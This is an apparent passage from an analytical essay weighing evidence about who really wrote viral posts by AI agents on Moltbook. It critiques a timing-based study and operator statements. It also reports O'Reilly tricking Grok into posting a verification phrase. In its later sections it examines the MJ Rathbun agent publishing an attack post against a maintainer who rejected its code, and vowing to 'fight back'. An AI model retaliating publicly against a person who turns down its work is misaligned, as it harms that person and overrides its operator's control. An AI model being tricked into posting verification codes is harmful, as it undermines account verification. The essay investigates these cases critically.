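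The 36.9% is out of date. It matches the human-influenced share in version 1, where 2,877 of 7,807 agents scored above 1.0. In version 2 that share was 54.8%, but Li kept the old comparison and the same test statistic. Using the new share reduces the difference from about 51 percentage points to 33, assuming the 87.7% would stay the same if recalculated.

A more serious problem is that coming back early can itself make an agent look irregular. The shutdown leaves a long gap in the record of any agent that posted before it and again soon after, but not in the record of an agent that never came back. Even if every agent on the site had posted at regular intervals, the early returners would have scored as irregular and those that stayed away as regular. Li could have avoided this by scoring each agent only on its posts from before the shutdown, then comparing how quickly the regular and irregular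 agents came back.

Li also gives two incompatible accounts of what the reset did. In his introduction, he says regular agents came back later because their operators had to notice the outage and log them in again. In his results, the share of agents scored as autonomous rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% between February 3 and 6, which he explains by saying that heartbeat-driven agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before human operators did. The accounts contradict each other on whether regular agents needed a human to log them in, even if irregular agents dominated the first six hours and regular ones the following days. Li treats both accounts as support for his method.

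If the reset affected every agent, a human had to act before any of them could return. The order of return would show how quickly operators reacted, which is weak evidence of who had been writing the posts, since an operator who checks on an agent every hour may still let it choose its own subjects.

Li's dates for the shutdown also conflict with the length he gives. He puts the start at 17:35 UTC on January 31 and the restart at 13:25 UTC on February 3, which is just under 68 hours, but he gives the length as approximately 44 hours. (With a 68-hour gap, the regular agent in the example above would score 1.61.) The most likely explanation is that the start date is wrong, because Li says in his introduction that the site went offline on February 1, and from 17:35 that day to the restart is 43 hours and 50 minutes. A January 31 start would also be too early to fit Wiz's account, in which the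 firm first contacted Moltbook about the exposed database at 21:48 that evening.

The closing date also affects Li's comparisons, because his methods section ends the "pre-breach" period at 17:35 on January 31. If the site closed a day later, he left out a full day of posts near the height of the excitement.

It is unclear whether the site was silent during the shutdown. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a burst of growth on February 2, which falls inside the shutdown on either dating, and Li counts 101 comments that day from four heavily automated accounts. Some parts of the site may have kept working, or some timestamps may be wrong. Either way, Li uses the shutdown to validate his method, so it needs better documentation than his paper provides.

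### Six viral themes and their first authors

To test the claim that humans seeded the viral content, Li used a list of keywords for each of six themes to find the earliest matching post or comment, then looked up its author's score. He also compared how common each theme was before the shutdown and after the restart, assuming that a theme that needed human effort would fade.

| Theme | First match (UTC) | First author's score | Fall in share of content after restart | Verdict in version 2 |
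|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | January 28, 19:25 | Above 1.0 | 2.53-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | January 29, 00:42 | Above 1.0 | 2.48-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | January 29, 20:40 | Above 1.0 | 2.88-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | January 30, 01:01 | 0.881 | 7.22-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| "My human" | Not given | None | 3.93-fold | Suggested by the platform |
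| Secret languages | Not given | None | 1.55-fold | Mixed |

The first post to match a keyword may have little to do with the theme. The keyword list for hostility to humans includes "humans are", which would also match a compliment. The list for consciousness includes "awareness" and "existence", and the post that Li identifies as the origin of that theme was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thinks the post was too sophisticated for "an untrained system" and looks like careful human writing. But the language models that people connect to OpenClaw are trained on a vast amount of such text and can easily produce it.

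Crustafarianism, a mock religion about crustaceans and moulting, has a clearer beginning. Its founding post read, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." In version 1, its author scored above 2.0, the most irregular category. Li adds that the absurd humour and specific numbers are signs of human composition. A person may well have had the idea, but the style is weak evidence for this, because a language model could write the same lines whether it was asked for a lobster religion or made one up unprompted.

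The score doesn't settle the question either, because it describes the account's whole posting record. An account could score high if a human prompted a dozen other posts but not this one. It could also score high with no human prompts at all, if the agent posted on both sides of the shutdown. To find out who started Crustafarianism, an investigator would need the agent's session log for the evening of January 29, or at least a statement from its operator.

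Li emphasizes that none of the themes began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this could easily have happened by chance. Only four of the six first authors had a score, and only 15.3% of the agents that Li could classify are autonomous. Four agents picked at random from that group would have a 51% chance of including no autonomous ones.

#### How hostility to humans changed category

In version 1, Li rated the anti-human theme "mixed" because the theme's first author scored 0.881. In version 2 the score was the same, but Li changed the verdict to "likely human-seeded" under a new rule, which also counts a theme as human-seeded if its share fell by more than half after the restart. The theme's share fell 3.05-fold in version 1 and 7.22-fold in version 2. Both falls exceed the rule's twofold threshold, so the rule would have changed the verdict even without the additional data.

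The larger fall is also hard to attribute to the shutdown. The share of anti-human content before the shutdown was 0.43% in both versions. After the restart, it was 0.14% in the data up to February 5 and 0.06% once Li added the next five days. If the fall had happened because operators had to log their agents in again, the share would have dropped right after the restart and recovered as they returned. Instead it kept falling, as one would expect of any fashion.

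A theme's share can also fall because people or agents post more of something else. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) sorts posts from the first twelve days by topic, and the first topic it lists is minting cryptocurrency tokens, which agents do by posting short blocks of code. A surge in these posts lowers the share of everything else. It could even lower Li's percentage for cryptocurrency, since a typical minting post contains none of the words on his list.

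Li does not apply the rule consistently. Posts about "my human" fell 3.93-fold, more than posts about consciousness or Crustafarianism, but he attributes that theme to SKILL.md, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. He explains the fall by a temporary disruption of those suggestions. The attribution is plausible and is probably the most useful result of the exercise, because it connects a theme to a line of instructions. But if disrupting automated suggestions can produce a fall of that size, such a fall does not show that humans were involved.

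The abstract of version 2 also presents the changed verdict in a misleading way. It states that four of the six themes "traced to accounts with irregular temporal signatures", but only three did by Li's own thresholds. The fourth is the anti-human theme, whose first author's timing was ambiguous.

### Other readings of the same timestamps

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Li's classification, or a critique that he has answered. But other researchers have studied the timing of Moltbook activity, and some draw the opposite conclusion from the same kind of pattern.

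Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the coefficient of variation of the intervals between posts for the 100 most active agents that were still posting in March. For 99 of them, it was above 0.7, the researchers' threshold for "irregular". They concluded that these accounts were automated. One had produced 58,995 posts and comments with a median interval of 0.012 seconds, far too fast for a person. Software that works through a batch of tasks and then waits for the next produces many tiny intervals and a few long ones, which results in a high coefficient.

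Their figures include comments, which Li left out partly to avoid distortion by accounts of this kind, so they don't refute his percentages, but they do refute the general idea that irregular timing points to a human. The team also suggests a natural baseline: an agent that watches a busy feed and decides independently whether to respond to each post. Its actions would follow a Poisson process, in which events happen at random at a constant average rate. The intervals in such a process have a standard deviation equal to their mean, so the coefficient is 1.0, which is Li's threshold for human influence. The 100 agents acted in bursts, so they did not fit this baseline, but an agent that did could fall on either side of the threshold by chance.

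Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, checked whether the agents they compared with their owners were really controlled by people. They looked for and found three signs of a timer in 44,588 posts from the first week: posts spread almost evenly over the day, many posts at night, and intervals that cluster around OpenClaw's default of 30 minutes. They flagged 942 agents, 8.8% of their sample, as possibly under human control, based on other signs in the timing.

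That is far from Li's 54.8%, but the signs Luo and colleagues use could have other explanations. Operators live in many time zones, so human posts could also be spread over the day and night. Moltbook limited agents to one post every 30 minutes, so anyone who posted as often as the site allowed would produce the same cluster, with or without a heartbeat. Luo and colleagues also assume that humans cannot write posts directly, which Wiz and others had shown to be wrong.

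Researchers disagree even about whether activity is spread evenly through the day. Brach and colleagues cite a finding from Zhang and colleagues' *Agents in the Wild* that activity peaks during business hours in North America and Europe, and they take it as a sign that humans often trigger the posts. But an agent on an office computer would also post mainly during business hours if its owner turned the computer off in the evening. The owner's habits would then determine when the agent posts without necessarily affecting what it writes.

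Timing is better evidence of whether several accounts are connected. Zhang and colleagues compared agents' activity in ten-minute windows and found 160 pairs that overlapped heavily. Li found that four accounts, including EnronEnjoyer and WinWard, wrote 32.4% of all the comments in his first ten days of data and posted nearly all of theirs on February 5. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be unlikely to keep gaps that short across 877 posts. Li concluded that one person controlled all four accounts, but he later found that their comments were more varied than usual, which he admits is evidence against a single operator.

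In that case Li treats mechanical precision as a sign of human control, while in his main test he treats regularity as a sign that no human is involved. Either reading can be right, because a script can run under a person's control or on its own. Speed, endurance and a long record of activity, such as the 59 hours documented for the agent MJ Rathbun, are good evidence that software was at work, but they don't show what instructions it was following.

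Li proposes a controlled experiment in which the researchers know which agents humans have prompted. The thirteen agents that Wilson and colleagues put on Moltbook may already provide part of the data, because they ran on a scheduler and nobody prompted them by hand. If many of them scored above 1.0, the threshold would be wrong.

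## What operators say they told their agents

An operator should know far more about an agent's instructions than its posting times can reveal, but may have reasons to lie.

To decide how far to trust an operator's statement, it helps to know whether it goes against the speaker's interest, whether the speaker can prove control of the agent, whether files or logs come with it, and whether the speaker made it before or after the publicity.

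### Testing a statement

Courts and historians give extra weight to a statement that harms the person who makes it, because few people lie to their own disadvantage. But statements about viral agents rarely harm the people who make them. After Karpathy had toned down his first reaction to Moltbook, The Verge quoted his complaint about fake posts "designed to convert attention into ad revenue sharing", meaning the payments X makes to popular accounts. People can earn that money by posting about a rebellious agent or about how they faked one. Denying that they gave an instruction can also help operators sell a product. Otto's promotion of its owner's product is better advertising if it seems independent than if the owner admits asking for it.

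A speaker can prove control of an agent by publishing an agreed phrase from its account or pointing to the registration code on X. The proof must show control at the time of the disputed post. Gizmodo's *It turns out social media for AI agents is a security nightmare* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, one of the researchers who found Moltbook's exposed database, as saying that an attacker could have hijacked any of 1.47 million accounts whose owners had not yet verified them. Someone who took over such an account on January 31 could publish the agreed phrase today without knowing anything about a post from January 29.

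If an operator releases an agent's files, as the operator of MJ Rathbun did with its SOUL.md, readers can check the operator's description against the text the agent received. An operator can edit a file before releasing it, so a copy is stronger evidence if someone else can confirm its date, such as a hosting company that keeps backups. Supporting material can also fail simple checks. The Hans India's *Moltbook's 'AI Uprising' Buzz Debunked* describes a bot that claimed to have locked its owner out of his accounts. The proof offered was a Yahoo screenshot that had circulated online for years. Another bot claimed to have taken over a credit card, but users noticed that the card number was invalid. These checks show that the events didn't happen as described, but not whether a person or a model made them up.

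An operator's description of the agent's setup is more convincing if it was given before the post became famous, when the operator had no public account to defend. An operator who speaks afterwards can repeat the coverage, so a late statement is more convincing if it includes something the coverage lacked and others can verify, such as the exact prompt or an unpublished draft that a third party received at the time.

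### Two admissions of staging

On February 1, the X user @KookCapitalLLC posted screenshots that, according to The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?*, showed how the user had directed a bot to post its plan to "overthrow humanity". But the user's caption claims that everything on the site is fake and "just humans posting through the backend", which would mean that no bot took part.

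An example request in *Moltbook Exposed*, a blog post by the developer Marco, supports the caption. The request sends a post titled "URGENT: My plan to overthrow humanity" directly to Moltbook's API, the interface through which programs post. The text begins with a complaint about a human owner, followed by "jk" and an explanation that anyone with an API key can post as an agent. Marco doesn't say who wrote the request, and the key in it is a placeholder, but the title and message are so close to the screenshots that it probably comes from the same demonstration. If so, there was no system prompt or persona file to recover, because a person wrote the whole post. Anyone who shared only the title, or the title and first line, left out the admission that it was a joke.

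The admission did the user no harm, but its central claim doesn't depend on the user's honesty, because other people can repeat the demonstration. *Humans can post on moltbook*, a post on the forum LessWrong, links to short scripts for repeating it.

The demonstration does not show that any other post was written by hand, so it cannot support the claim that everything on the site is fake. A software engineer, @0xCygaar, made a slightly weaker claim, that most of the top posts were "just humans pretending to be AI", which The Daily Dot called unverifiable. He argued that an agent left to itself posts only "random AI slop". That might be true of his own agent, but other operators use different models and persona files.

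Marco goes further and attributes every viral manifesto to a human who put that content into soul.md, but he publishes no such file from a viral agent. He also applies different standards to different posts. He dismisses a post by an agent named Nexus about organizing against humans, then praises an agent, also named Nexus, for finding and reporting a bug in Moltbook "autonomously". An operator could have asked for the bug report as easily as for the threat, and without the instructions Marco has no better evidence for his praise than for his dismissal.

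O'Reilly's admission about the verified Grok account differs from the others because it includes a method that left a public trace. He told The Verge that he interacted with Grok on X and tricked it into posting Moltbook's code phrase for an account he named Grok-1. Gizmodo also reports the trick. Astral Codex Ten says that someone had earlier admitted to using "an exploit". That person was probably O'Reilly, although Astral Codex Ten doesn't name him and The Verge doesn't mention the account's message about Musk.

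O'Reilly had little to lose by admitting this, since finding such weaknesses is his job. His admission is credible because Grok's own account on X had to publish the code phrase, so X holds the record of the verification, rather than O'Reilly, who claims to have arranged it. Anyone who finds that post can see that the verification was real and that a user had prompted it.

The admission explains the verified badge, which meant that the real Grok had confirmed the account. The story that spread left out the request that led Grok to do so. O'Reilly's account of the trick doesn't cover who wrote the message about Musk. He could have typed it himself or asked any language model for it. The real Grok is unlikely to have written it because, as Alexander pointed out, it lacked the software an agent needs to post on Moltbook.

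Someone later asked the real Grok to write a message to Moltbook, and Alexander reprinted the reply. Grok called itself "the real one", claimed to have been "lurking hard" and urged the agents to keep building "persistent souls". A screenshot without the request would make it look as if Grok had decided on its own to address other AIs.

Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune that he had directed his AI agent to register a million users on Moltbook. The site claimed about 1.6 million users at the time, so if he is right, one person's instruction produced more than half of them. Moltbook could check this in its registration records, where a million accounts from one source should be easy to find.

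### "While I slept"

The owner of the agent that founded Crustafarianism denied having staged it. ForkLog's *Artificial Intelligence Forms Lobster-Themed 'Cult'* reprints a January 30 post by X user rk (@ranking091), which begins "my ai agent built a religion while i slept" and continues "i woke up to 43 prophets". According to rk, the agent got access to Moltbook, then designed the faith, built a website and wrote the theology. Alexander adds that the owner was watching closely and called the process "self organizing".

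The statement does badly on all four questions. It makes the owner look like the keeper of a remarkable agent, so it does not go against the owner's interest. The lines ForkLog reprinted contain no persona file, log or proof of control, though control should be easy to check because Moltbook displays owners' X handles. Although rk spoke before most of the press coverage, the post was itself part of the publicity. The statement may still be true, but readers have little besides rk's word for it.

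Even if every word of the denial is true, it only rules out messages sent while rk slept. Before going to bed, rk could have told the agent to start a religion, and SOUL.md could have described a prophet or a prankster. The agent's name, Memeothy, might come from a persona rk designed for jokes, or the model might have picked it when it registered. The only instruction rk mentions is the one to join Moltbook. A retelling in which the agent simply invented a religion omits that instruction and everything the agent then saw on the site.

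A model could plausibly have come up with the idea without being asked. Alexander notes that language models without human tasks tend to found religions, usually with flowery language about light and awakening, and he describes Crustafarianism's divine Claw as a lobster-themed version of that light. The lobster theme would have come from the names Moltbook and OpenClaw. If so, the religion came from the model's tendencies and the platform's text, and rk's surprise was genuine.

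Alexander nevertheless suspected human help, because agents on Moltbook were much better at founding things than at continuing them, and he did not know how Crustafarianism had overcome this limit. The statement about sleeping covers only the founding, so the owner could have started steering the agent the next morning, once the religion had an audience.

rk also cannot say what the 43 prophets were told. Each was another agent, or a person posing as one, and most presumably had operators other than rk. Some of those operators may have seen the announcement and told their agents to join. "Self organizing" is a claim about all of these agents, but rk could have known the instructions of only one.

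Parts of the story can be checked without rk's files. *The Moltbook Illusion* dates the first Crustafarian post it found to 20:40 UTC on January 29, which was early or mid-afternoon across the mainland United States but after two in the morning in India. If rk lived in New York and kept normal hours, rk was awake when the religion began. Posts and replies from rk's X account on earlier days would suggest a time zone, and any made that night would contradict rk's claim to have been asleep. The prophets' join times would show when there were 43 of them, and so roughly when rk woke up.

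The website's domain registration offers another check, since registering a domain usually leaves a dated public record and somebody has to provide the means of payment. A registration from before the founding post would suggest a plan, unless the agent had made it earlier the same day. One made during the night would fit rk's account, but it would also fit an instruction given at bedtime.

Only the agent's records could fully confirm the denial. The claim that nobody asked for the religion would be well supported if the session log and files from that evening contained nothing about religions, prophets or lobsters beyond the software's branding, and rk's last message was about something else. One message such as "start a cult and recruit other bots" would refute it. A line in SOUL.md about being a mystic would make it misleading, though still literally true. *The Moltbook Illusion* found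 that the founding account posted at irregular times, but this doesn't show which of these possibilities is correct.

### ChaosGPT and Truth Terminal

The instructions behind Crustafarianism are missing. ChaosGPT, from 2023, shows that people can leave the instructions out of a story even when the operator has disclosed them. Its operator gave it a destructive goal, and the public could see that goal. This is the best kind of operator's statement because the instruction came with the output from the beginning. People can retell the episode as an AI deciding to attack humanity only by leaving out the goal its operator gave it.

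Truth Terminal, from 2024, is harder to reconstruct. Its creator described his part in both its training and its posting, and a retelling that presents the posts as the bot's own views omits both. His part in the posting resembles the human involvement on Moltbook, but training changes the model itself and doesn't have to leave any text in the context. An investigator could obtain the complete system prompt and session log of such an agent and still find no sign of why it writes as it does. The creator's account, or the training data, may be the only evidence of this kind of influence.

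### False confessions

An admission of fakery can itself be false, since claiming a hoax also earns attention. People tend to believe an admission more readily than a denial because it sounds like a confession.

Peter Girnus, a security researcher, said on X that he had written the manifesto Andrej Karpathy shared. Complex's *Moltbook, a Social Network Platform for AI, Reportedly Had Humans Influencing It* reports his claim that it took him 20 minutes but leaves open whether he is telling the truth. If he is, his authorship, which the viral version left out, fully explains the manifesto, since no agent would have chosen its subject or words.

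Girnus often writes in the first person about things that never happened. In *Fact Check*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk (2026) concluded that Girnus's story of owning eleven properties in the metaverse, including a villa supposedly bought for $214,000, was satire. Schenk found that Girnus had also posed as a vice president at OpenAI and as "Director of National Sentiment Alignment" at the coffee chain Tim Hortons, and had freely admitted to satire in the past. A screenshot of the metaverse story's opening still went viral.

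Schenk did not examine the Moltbook claim, and it could be true even though Girnus is a satirist. But his record of inventing stories makes his confession much weaker evidence than a confession would normally be. The figure of 20 minutes adds little credibility, because his invented stories are also full of exact figures.

If the claim is true, he could easily prove it. The account that published the manifesto should be linked to his X handle, or he should be able to say whose handle it is linked to and show that he controlled the account at the time. Complex mentions no such proof.

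His claim also fits poorly with MIT Technology Review's explanation that somebody placed the post to advertise an app. A security researcher playing a prank and a seller promoting a product would have had different motives and probably different accounts. If the two stories describe different people, at most one is right about who wrote the post, and the other is mistaken or invented, so they can't simply be counted as two pieces of evidence that a human was behind it.

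## The persona file behind the MJ Rathbun attack post

The owner of the agent that founded Crustafarianism asked readers to take a denial on trust. The operator of MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent that offered code to scientific software projects, made a similar denial but also released the agent's persona file. In February 2026 the agent had published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who turned down its code. Shambaugh's series of four blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, described the attack as the work of an autonomous agent and a first-of-its-kind case of misaligned AI behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what people want from the system. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* found the coverage too credulous.

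The persona file contains lines that fit the attack well, but no outsider knows whether all of them were in the file on the day of the post, or what the operator typed that evening.

### From a closed pull request to an attack

On February 10, the agent opened a pull request (a proposed code change) at matplotlib. This Python library for drawing charts has about 130 million downloads a month, according to Longterm Wiki. The change replaced one function for combining arrays with a faster equivalent. In its description, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, the agent listed two speed gains, the larger a 36% reduction in time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. It attributed the measurements to the issue (an entry in the project's task list) that proposed the change.

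Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code and had reserved this issue for beginners. He had written up the issue himself as a practice task, which he says took longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided the speedup was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having, so they would not have merged it from anyone.

Within 30 to 40 minutes of the closure, according to Longterm Wiki's timeline, the agent published a roughly 1,100-word post accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping. It then linked to the post in a comment on the closed request. The next day, Willison (2026) quoted part of that comment, including the accusation that Shambaugh's "prejudice" was hurting matplotlib.

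The agent also published an account of what it had done, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It lists the commands the agent used to look up Shambaugh's profile and his earlier pull requests. At least seven of those had improved performance, and the agent based its accusation on the contrast: "his 25% speedup merged, my 36% speedup closed". But Shambaugh had done the benchmarking for the issue, so the 36% was his own measurement. One section is headed "Counterattack", and the lessons at the end include "Fight back". The next steps include an appeal to other maintainers and a record of future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

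This account does not mention an operator. That is weak evidence that no operator was involved, because the account is a blog post, not a session log, and an agent that received a message from its operator had no particular reason to tell readers.

An apology followed, in a post whose web address, as listed by Longterm Wiki, includes the word "truce" and is also dated February 11. The agent kept submitting code to other projects, and Shambaugh asked whoever was running it to come forward. "We need to see the history of its SOUL.md document," he wrote. As proof, he asked anyone claiming to run the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Asking for the history was sensible because a single copy would show only what the file contained when it was copied.

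### What the operator admits and denies

Six days after the attack, the operator published an anonymous statement on the agent's blog. *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun*, an aggregator page, preserves an excerpt that begins, "First, I'm a human typing this post." The operator had set the agent up about two weeks earlier as a kind of social experiment, to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched it between models from several companies.

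The passages that Shambaugh quotes describe standing instructions as well as messages. The operator told the agent to create scheduled reminders to check mentions on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, and to respond to issues there. The operator also told it to build a website, blog frequently about its work and "document engagement on GitHub". An agent with these instructions would likely react to a closed pull request and write about it in public. The operator had already asked for blog posts about such encounters, so the agent didn't need a specific order to write one about Shambaugh. It remains unclear where the post's hostility came from.

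By this account, the operator's messages were short. One was "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment or a mention, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent passed on the angry reactions to its post, the operator wrote only "you should act more professional".

The statement doesn't include any reply the operator may have sent between the closure and the attack. If the agent reported the closure as it reported other comments, and the operator answered in the usual way, a user instruction to respond arrived less than an hour before the post. Even then, the operator could truthfully deny ordering an attack.

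One sentence of the denial, as Shambaugh quotes it, also runs three statements together without punctuation. The operator first denies having told the agent to attack Shambaugh's GitHub profile, then says "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", and finally denies having reviewed the post. Read literally, the middle statement is a confession. A "not" is probably missing, because the statements on either side are denials, the operator had just claimed not to know why the agent wrote the post, and the whole text is full of slips. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported the statement as a denial. The literal reading is still possible, since "respond how you want" does tell an agent how to respond.

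The AI Incident Database has the sentence in the same form, but its text is copied from Shambaugh's post, so it can't show whether the operator left out the word or Shambaugh lost it. The statement appeared on a website that the agent built from files in a GitHub repository, which keeps earlier versions, so the original file there should show which happened. Checking originals matters in this case because Ars Technica withdrew an article about the attack after Shambaugh pointed out that it attributed quotations to him that he had never written. The magazine admitted that an AI tool had made them up.

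The statement is better evidence than rk's. The operator makes the embarrassing admission that they ran an agent with little supervision and didn't read what it published, though they deny the one act that would be worse. The writer very likely controlled the agent. The statement appeared on the agent's blog, and the agent's GitHub account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. The blog post alone is not quite proof, since outsiders could propose changes to the site through pull requests. The statement also came with a file, but without logs and after a week of publicity.

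The agent had given a somewhat different account of the operator's messages. In a comment that Shambaugh quotes, it wrote that it had been told after the matplotlib incident to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing". Shambaugh counts the comment as support for the operator's story. The timing matches, but the wording is different, and the operator claimed to have sent only the one line about being professional. The operator may have sent more messages than they admitted, perhaps later that week, or the agent may have loosely paraphrased the message or invented its version. In the same comment, the agent named its own account, "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", as the one that deployed it. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised against giving it much weight.

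### SOUL.md and the OpenClaw default

The published persona file is about a page long. It clearly differs from the parts of OpenClaw's default SOUL.md that Shambaugh had quoted in an earlier post.

| OpenClaw default | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|
| "You're becoming someone." | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| "be genuinely helpful" | No equivalent; the first rule is "Just answer." |
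| "have opinions" | "Have strong opinions," with an order to stop hedging |
| "be resourceful before asking" | "Be resourceful. Always figure it out first." |
| No equivalent | "Don't stand down." |
| No equivalent | "Champion Free Speech." |
| "This file is yours to evolve." | Unchanged |

The changes all encourage the agent to think more of itself and defer less. The line most closely related to the attack is "Don't stand down", which is followed by an instruction not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you" and to push back when necessary. A model given this text and then refused because it was not human could easily treat the refusal as bullying. *Two Hours of War* reflects that attitude in its references to discrimination and to not accepting it quietly.

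Other lines in the file forbid the attack, or at least discourage it. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the file has "Don't be an asshole." It also includes the phrase "charm over cruelty". Neither restricts the agent much, because the first is vague and its paragraph ends with "Everything else is fair game", while the second appears with "no sugarcoating". An agent that believes it has been wronged can write a harsh post and still consider it honest. Nothing in the file requires the agent to ask the operator before publishing something about a named person.

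Shambaugh is struck by how ordinary the document is. He points out that it contains no jailbreak, meaning text designed to defeat a model's safety training, and no instruction to be malicious. He thinks it is easy to see how a file about strong opinions, calling things out and free speech led to a rant against someone who had rejected the work of a "God".

A persona file with this many instructions will have a line that matches almost anything the agent does, so finding one afterwards is weaker evidence than it seems. If the agent had replied to Shambaugh with a polite joke, readers could have traced that to "Be funny" and "charm over cruelty". The file also contains "Brevity is mandatory", with one sentence as the target, but the agent wrote 1,100 words. Running the agent repeatedly with and without a line would be a much better test of whether that line influenced the post.

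#### Who wrote which line

Two lines look as if a person typed them, because they contain mistakes that language models rarely make: "Your a scientific programming God!" and the free speech line, with its "USA 1st ammendment". Others look machine-written, such as the remark that well-placed swearing "hits different than sterile corporate praise". One line changes speaker in the middle: "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so." Here "you" must be the operator, though elsewhere it is the agent. The operator may have asked for an agent that speaks up in such cases, and a model may have turned the request into a rule. Whoever worded a line may therefore not be the one who added it to the file.

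An agent can rewrite its own SOUL.md, and the operator says the agent spent some time on Moltbook early on. According to Shambaugh, the operator doesn't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the file or changed.

If we don't know when "Don't stand down" was added to the file, it could be a result of the quarrel rather than a cause. On February 11 the agent publicly concluded that it should fight back and not accept discrimination, and the file included an invitation to record what it learned about itself. A line about not letting humans bully it is the kind of update the agent might have added. The operator published the file six days after the attack, so the agent had plenty of time to make the change.

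Agents vary in how much they change their files in two weeks. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* reports that its writer's agent had a SOUL.md of mostly stock text, plus a short section on things it had learned. MJ Rathbun's file differs from the default almost from the first line. This suggests that somebody rewrote it on purpose, or told the agent to, though one other agent is not much of a comparison.

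### Shambaugh's three hypotheses

Shambaugh sets out three ways in which the post could have come about and gives odds for each.

1. **Autonomous operation, 75%.** The agent wrote and published the post without the operator's instruction, review or approval. Shambaugh treats this as a range between two extremes. In 1-A, the operator wrote a combative SOUL.md, and the attack was a predictable result, even if unintended. In 1-B, the agent edited the file into that state by itself.
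2. **Operator direction, 20%.** The operator told the agent to write the post, or saw it happening and approved.
3. **A human posing as an agent, 5%.** A person wrote the post, or produced it by hand in a chat session.

He thinks the most likely explanation is between 1-A and 1-B, in which the operator wrote some lines, the agent made some edits, and no one specifically ordered it to retaliate. He does not divide the 75% between the two.

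The 75% includes 1-A, the case in which a persona file makes the attack likely, so it is not the probability that the attack was spontaneous. In 1-A, the operator would have written standing instructions to resist humans who turn the agent away, and the agent would have complied in an extreme way. A few days earlier, in his second post, Shambaugh had counted an operator who told the agent in its SOUL.md to retaliate as a human behind the attack, along with one who prompted it directly. By the time he gave odds, he had classed the operator who wrote a combative file under autonomous operation.

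The first two hypotheses are also hard to separate. Suppose the agent reported the closed pull request and the operator replied "you respond, dont ask me", which the operator says was the usual reply. That tells the agent to respond but not what to say, so it could count toward either the 75% or the 20%, depending on how the hypotheses are defined.

### Testing the clues

Most of Shambaugh's evidence is useful for ruling out a human impostor, but much less of it helps determine whether the operator gave the agent an order.

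#### The 59 hours

Shambaugh publicly asked for a plot of the agent's activity on GitHub. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to collect the data, and Shambaugh then assembled and made available a fuller set. The agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into this period, which also included the pull request and the apology.

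A person could not have kept this up, so software was running the account. But an operator can message a running agent in a few seconds without leaving a trace on GitHub, so the activity record would look the same if the operator had typed "write a post about this guy" in hour seven. Shambaugh lists the operator's ability to do this among the evidence for the second hypothesis. He also calls the 59 hours good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, which is right only if "autonomously" means that no person was carrying out the steps.

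The start and end of the block may be more informative than its middle. A timer alone wouldn't explain why the agent began on a Tuesday evening and stopped on a Friday morning. Somebody may have started it, given it a new task or changed its model, or it may have run out of credit with a model provider. If the operator was at the keyboard on Tuesday evening, the last human input could have come about eight hours before the attack, and nobody has said what that input was.

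Shambaugh also tried to plot the agent's activity by time of day. He thinks the result showed when American users were awake, because much of that activity was in response to other people.

#### Speed and style

Shambaugh reasonably concludes that nobody did the research and writing by hand. Typing 1,100 words at 40 words a minute takes about 28 minutes, not counting the research into his history, and the agent published more than one post of about a thousand words. Shambaugh also found factual errors typical of language models, along with stylistic habits such as dashes, bold text and short lead-in questions.

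This rules out a person who wrote every word, but not one who pasted the facts into a chatbot and published the answer, which could take ten minutes. Shambaugh includes that possibility in his third hypothesis. The better evidence against it is in the clumsy details of *Two Hours of War*. The agent first posted a link in the wrong format, then deleted the comment and posted it again. It saved the post in two folders because it was unsure which one the website used. Somebody working by hand would normally copy the address from a browser, while a program that builds the address from a file name could easily get it wrong. Readers can confirm the two folders in the repository's history without relying on the agent's word.

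For the third hypothesis, Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study, which he reads as estimating that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. That figure is Ning Li's 54.8%, which measures irregular posting times, so it shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of human authorship on Moltbook, let alone on GitHub. Shambaugh's 5% estimate for this hypothesis is already low, and it could be lower without the study's support.

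#### Two kinds of apostrophe

The operator's statement has curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight ones. Shambaugh infers that the operator wrote the statement in a word processor and pasted it in, and therefore that the statement and the posts have different writers.

Checking this requires the source files. The agent wrote *Two Hours of War*, but the post also has curly apostrophes on the website, probably because the publishing software converts plain ones when it builds a page. Shambaugh presumably compared the source files.

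If he is right about the source files, the apostrophes support the claim that a person wrote the statement and a program wrote the posts. They don't show whether anyone told the agent to attack Shambaugh, because it would produce the same plain apostrophes either way.

In the copy of SOUL.md that Shambaugh published, the apostrophes are straight everywhere except in the paragraph that begins "Don't stand down", where all four are curly. That paragraph seems to have entered the file by a different route from the rest. Phones and word processors produce curly apostrophes, so if the agent reliably writes straight ones, the operator is more likely to have written it. This favours 1-A over 1-B for the most important line in the file, and makes it less likely that the agent added the line as a lesson from the quarrel.

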